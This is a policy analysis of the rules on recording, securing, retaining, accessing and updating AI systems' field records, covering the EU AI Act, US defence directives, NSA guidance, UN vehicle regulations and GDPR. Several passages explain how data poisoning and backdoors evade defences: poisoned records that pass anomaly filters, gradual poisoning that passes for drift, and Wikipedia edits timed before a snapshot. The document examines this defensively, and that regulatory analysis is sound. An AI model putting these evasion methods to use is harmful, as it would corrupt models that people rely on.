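The rules on field records come from weapons policy, product safety, vehicle approval, privacy law and government security advice, and no single law covers a record from the unit to the archive. Only some of these rules are binding, and the most detailed advice on securing data is voluntary.

### What a system must record

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include systems that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices. The logs must help people recognise dangerous situations, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor it in use.

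The Act mostly leaves makers to decide which events to log. It is specific only about remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. Article 12 does not mention intermediate decision steps, so a maker could probably comply without the cognitive instrumentation that IDA calls for.

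These duties have not started yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that need safety approval. The National Law Review reported the new dates that month. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also leaves cars and drones largely to their own safety laws, though the survey drone's model might still count as high-risk if it served as a safety component of the electricity supply.

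Directive 3000.09 is binding within the US Department of Defense and covers autonomous weapons. Its testing rules, which the 2025 guidebook reprints, require the department to collect system data after a weapon's first operational tests, as the department's chief operational tester directs. The rules do not specify which data to collect.

Porter and colleagues wanted built-in recording to be a formal requirement, but the Department of Defense's guidebook "is not a directive" and presents cognitive instrumentation as one of several practices that may not suit every programme. The guidebook also recommends government-owned software architectures with built-in hooks for this instrumentation. Federal law requires a modular, open design, but not the hooks. The department warns that open designs may show an adversary how a system works.

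### How makers must protect the records

The fullest advice is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is advisory. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA "encouraged" defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

The NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only database that records where data came from and every later change. Whoever revises a record signs the revision, preferably with a quantum-resistant signature, and the database stores the revised version as a new entry. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stops the run and audits the whole database. These measures would not stop a contractor from signing a wrong label.

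They also recommend AES-256 encryption, certified storage devices and secure erasure before anyone reuses or discards a drive. Erasure matters for deployed units as well as servers, since the Berlin researchers recovered a deleted video from a Tesla computer. User feedback should get the same protection as training data, a sensible rule because a few false ratings can change a model.

The agencies' advice on poisoned data is weaker:

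- They suggest adding clean data to outnumber false examples, provided that the false ones are few. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that extra clean text did little to dilute a simple backdoor.
- They recommend removing statistically unusual records, but Koh and colleagues had already shown that attackers can design false records to pass such filters.
- They say that a gradual change in a model's performance is more likely to be natural drift, and an abrupt one more likely to be an attack. But a patient attacker can work gradually, and the first snow can fall overnight.

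The work on partition voting gives better support to their suggestion to combine several models' answers.

The guidance explains how a model can reveal its training data, but not how stolen records could help someone copy a model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a voluntary taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, covers model extraction. It classifies attacks on predictive systems partly by what the attacker controls or can access, including training data, the model, source code and queries. It has no separate category for attackers who have a log of other people's queries.

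ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a voluntary European standard, EN 304 223. It treats data pipelines as a source of AI-specific risks, including data poisoning, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. Its predecessor, which ETSI (2025) announced that April, set out 13 core principles and 72 more detailed ones across five phases of a system's life. ETSI based that version on a UK government code of practice, which tells operators to log system and user actions and advises them to check the logs for signs of poisoning.

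Binding rules are less specific about methods. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not prescribe signatures, hash trees or any other technique. EU privacy law also requires appropriate security for personal data.

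The US Congress addressed both attacks that IDA describes in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the Department of Defense to set a department-wide policy on threats that include model extraction, data leakage and tampering. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework that covers data poisoning and the theft of AI systems or data. The department must then make the framework's practices binding on contractors, through its purchasing rules or similar action.

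Section 1513 expressly covers data used to develop a system, so it includes field records once a maker trains on them. It is less clear whether the section covers a record still on a drone's memory card. The security must be proportionate to the risk of theft or tampering, and the department must weigh it against how much it would slow development.

UN Regulation 155 binds carmakers in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. Manufacturers must have an approved process for managing cyber risks and must keep monitoring for attacks after the sale. Cars must be able to supply the data needed to analyse an attack. The regulation's list of threats includes deleting or altering a car's event logs.

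### How long makers must keep them

Under Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Other EU or national law, especially privacy law, can override this minimum.

Six months of text logs are much easier to store than six months of images. A survey drone that classified ten frames a second for four hours a day would make about 26 million classifications in 182 days. At 512 bytes each, the log entries would take up 13 gigabytes, while the frames, at 2 megabytes each, would take up 52 terabytes. The Act requires event logs but does not clearly require keeping the frames, although engineers may be unable to explain an error without them.

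The NSA and its partners prefer an append-only database but accept that an organisation may need to delete material that is no longer relevant. They do not recommend a retention period.

### When investigators need what privacy law removes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and forbids keeping it longer than that purpose requires. These limits can apply to a drone's picture of a pylon, which may also show a person in a garden or a car's number plate.

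The AI Act gives a maker a legal ground for keeping the logs that the Act requires. But Article 12 sets out the purposes of logging without listing the events to record, so the maker can't be sure how much detail the duty justifies. Keeping every frame in case an investigator wants it would be hard to defend, while a log of only labels and times might satisfy a privacy officer but be too sparse to explain an accident.

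Blurring faces before storage only partly solves the problem. It works well for checking insulators, but if a drone hits a walker, investigators may need to see exactly what its camera showed. The maker could blur ordinary frames immediately and keep a sealed original for a few days, extending that period only after an accident. That schedule would lose the evidence of a fault that nobody noticed for a month.

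The GDPR also lets people ask for the deletion of their data in some circumstances. If the maker grants a request to delete a frame that was used to train version 7, the frame's hash stays in the training list, but engineers can no longer rebuild that version exactly. The hash might itself count as personal data if the maker could still link it to the person.

A company can be fined for how it collects training data even when the collection itself is lawful. In 2022 the data protection authority of Lower Saxony, in Germany, fined Volkswagen €1.1 million over a car that had filmed traffic in Austria in 2019 to test and train a driver-assistance system. The car had no signs telling people about its cameras. Volkswagen also had no data-processing contract with the firm that drove the car and had not assessed the privacy risks. The authority did not object to the research drives themselves.

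A court can also require a company to keep records it had promised to delete. In May 2025 a US judge hearing the *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments. Its duty to preserve new conversations ended that September, but for several months it held more conversations than it wanted to, which increased the amount of data a thief could have stolen.

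### Who may see them

The AI Act lets authorities demand a high-risk system's logs if they give reasons, and lets them inspect its training and test data. Litigants may also get access. In the OpenAI case, the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also gives users of connected products in the EU the right to obtain data that their use generates. A power company could probably ask for its drones' battery and position readings. The law generally excludes information that a maker derives from raw data, so it may not cover the vision model's scores.

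Military testers may have less access to vendors' data than a power company does. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that vendors may call key data proprietary and refuse to share it with independent government evaluators. Vendors may also use their own labels and formats, because no contract or standard requires common ones. The department needs to secure access in its contracts before it pays for the system.

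The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding internal procedures for operational tests of AI systems. It requires testers to use an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data, and to withhold that set from developers. This protects against some attacks in which false records reach both training and testing. The manual does not apply to generative AI or to systems that learn by trial and reward.

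The NSA and its partners advise organisations to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. If a drone's sensor data is secret, its logged decisions should generally be secret too.

### How makers must control updates

UN Regulation 156 sets binding rules for carmakers' software updates. Manufacturers must record software versions, identify the cars an update is for, and check that the update will work on them. They must also assess whether the update affects safety or anything the authorities have approved, and protect it from tampering. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state.

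This regulation is designed for manufacturers that release identifiable software versions, though it does not require batching. A car that kept changing its own model's weights would be hard to fit into that process. The regulation also controls the release more closely than the training data, so a poisoned model could arrive in a correctly signed and documented update.

The AI Act is more permissive about continuous learning. A maker can describe planned changes during the first assessment and then make them without a new assessment each time, much as the FDA allows for medical devices. Article 15 requires makers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

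Directive 3000.09 requires the Department of Defense to retest autonomous weapons after changes and confirm that the changes have not damaged critical safety features. Some changes may require the whole system to repeat its operational tests. Testers must also confirm that the algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data.

Fifty-eight countries support a non-binding 2023 declaration on military AI, but Russia, China and India do not. Under the declaration, governments should check that military systems which keep learning have not lost critical safety features.

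The NSA and its partners call for verification and validation every time new data or user feedback enters a model. They also warn about attackers who know when a developer will copy a dataset. Wikipedia publishes copies twice a month at known times, so someone could add false text to pages shortly before a copy is made, and the copy would include it even if volunteers later corrected the pages. The agencies cite an estimate that such edits could poison as much as 6.5 percent of Wikipedia.

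A maker that assembles its training data on the first of every month has the same weakness. Holding each batch for a week before training would give reviewers more time but delay every update by a week.

### The stages with the thinnest rules

The rules are thinnest on the first and third stages, where records can be wrong before anyone signs them.

| Stage | Main binding rules | Main advice | Largest gap |
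|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | AI Act: log events; Directive 3000.09: collect data from fielded weapons | Department of Defense: cognitive instrumentation | Genuine recordings of staged scenes |
| Record | UN Regulation 155: protect cars' event logs | NSA: encryption and certified storage | Units that an enemy has captured |
| Collate | AI Act: manage labelling and data preparation | NSA: sign every revision | Wrong labels from authorised people |
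| Transmit | UN Regulation 155: protect cars' communications | NSA: strong encryption | What message sizes and timing reveal |
| Store | AI Act: keep logs for six months | NSA: signed, append-only database | Stolen logs that help to copy a model |

At the collation stage, Article 10 of the AI Act requires makers to manage how they label and clean their data, but it doesn't require a second person to check the labels. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to document how they prepared each dataset. This documentation would help them trace a wrong label but might not prevent one.

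Falsified test records also get little attention. In its taxonomy, NIST uses "testing data control" for an attacker who alters a deployed model's inputs, not one who corrupts the evidence used to decide whether to release the model. The manual's independent test set comes closest to a binding defence.

### Compliance and enforcement so far

The clearest evidence of compliance comes from cars. UN Regulation 155 has applied to all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan there that year because its older design did not meet the requirements. But the rule was already in force when outsiders found Cariad's archive open, so approval of a car does not guarantee that its maker's cloud storage is secure.

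The AI Act's high-risk duties have not begun to apply, so nobody can show compliance with them yet. Once they do, a company that breaches them can face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large firms. Meeting the ETSI standard may help a maker prepare, but it isn't a formal route to compliance with a particular law. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no associated directive or regulation in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

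In the United States, the department-wide policy was due by 16 June 2026, 180 days after the NDAA became law. A report to Congress on the department's AI security was due by 31 August. Neither section requires the department to publish these documents, so outsiders may not learn what they contain. Section 1513 sets a deadline for a progress update on its framework, but none for completing the framework.

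Congress wanted the department to build that framework on existing schemes, including its cybersecurity certification for contractors. On 13 July the Pentagon suspended the certification's second phase, due to start in November, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The suspension leaves Section 1513 in place but may delay the checks that would show whether contractors comply.

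The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act includes a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.
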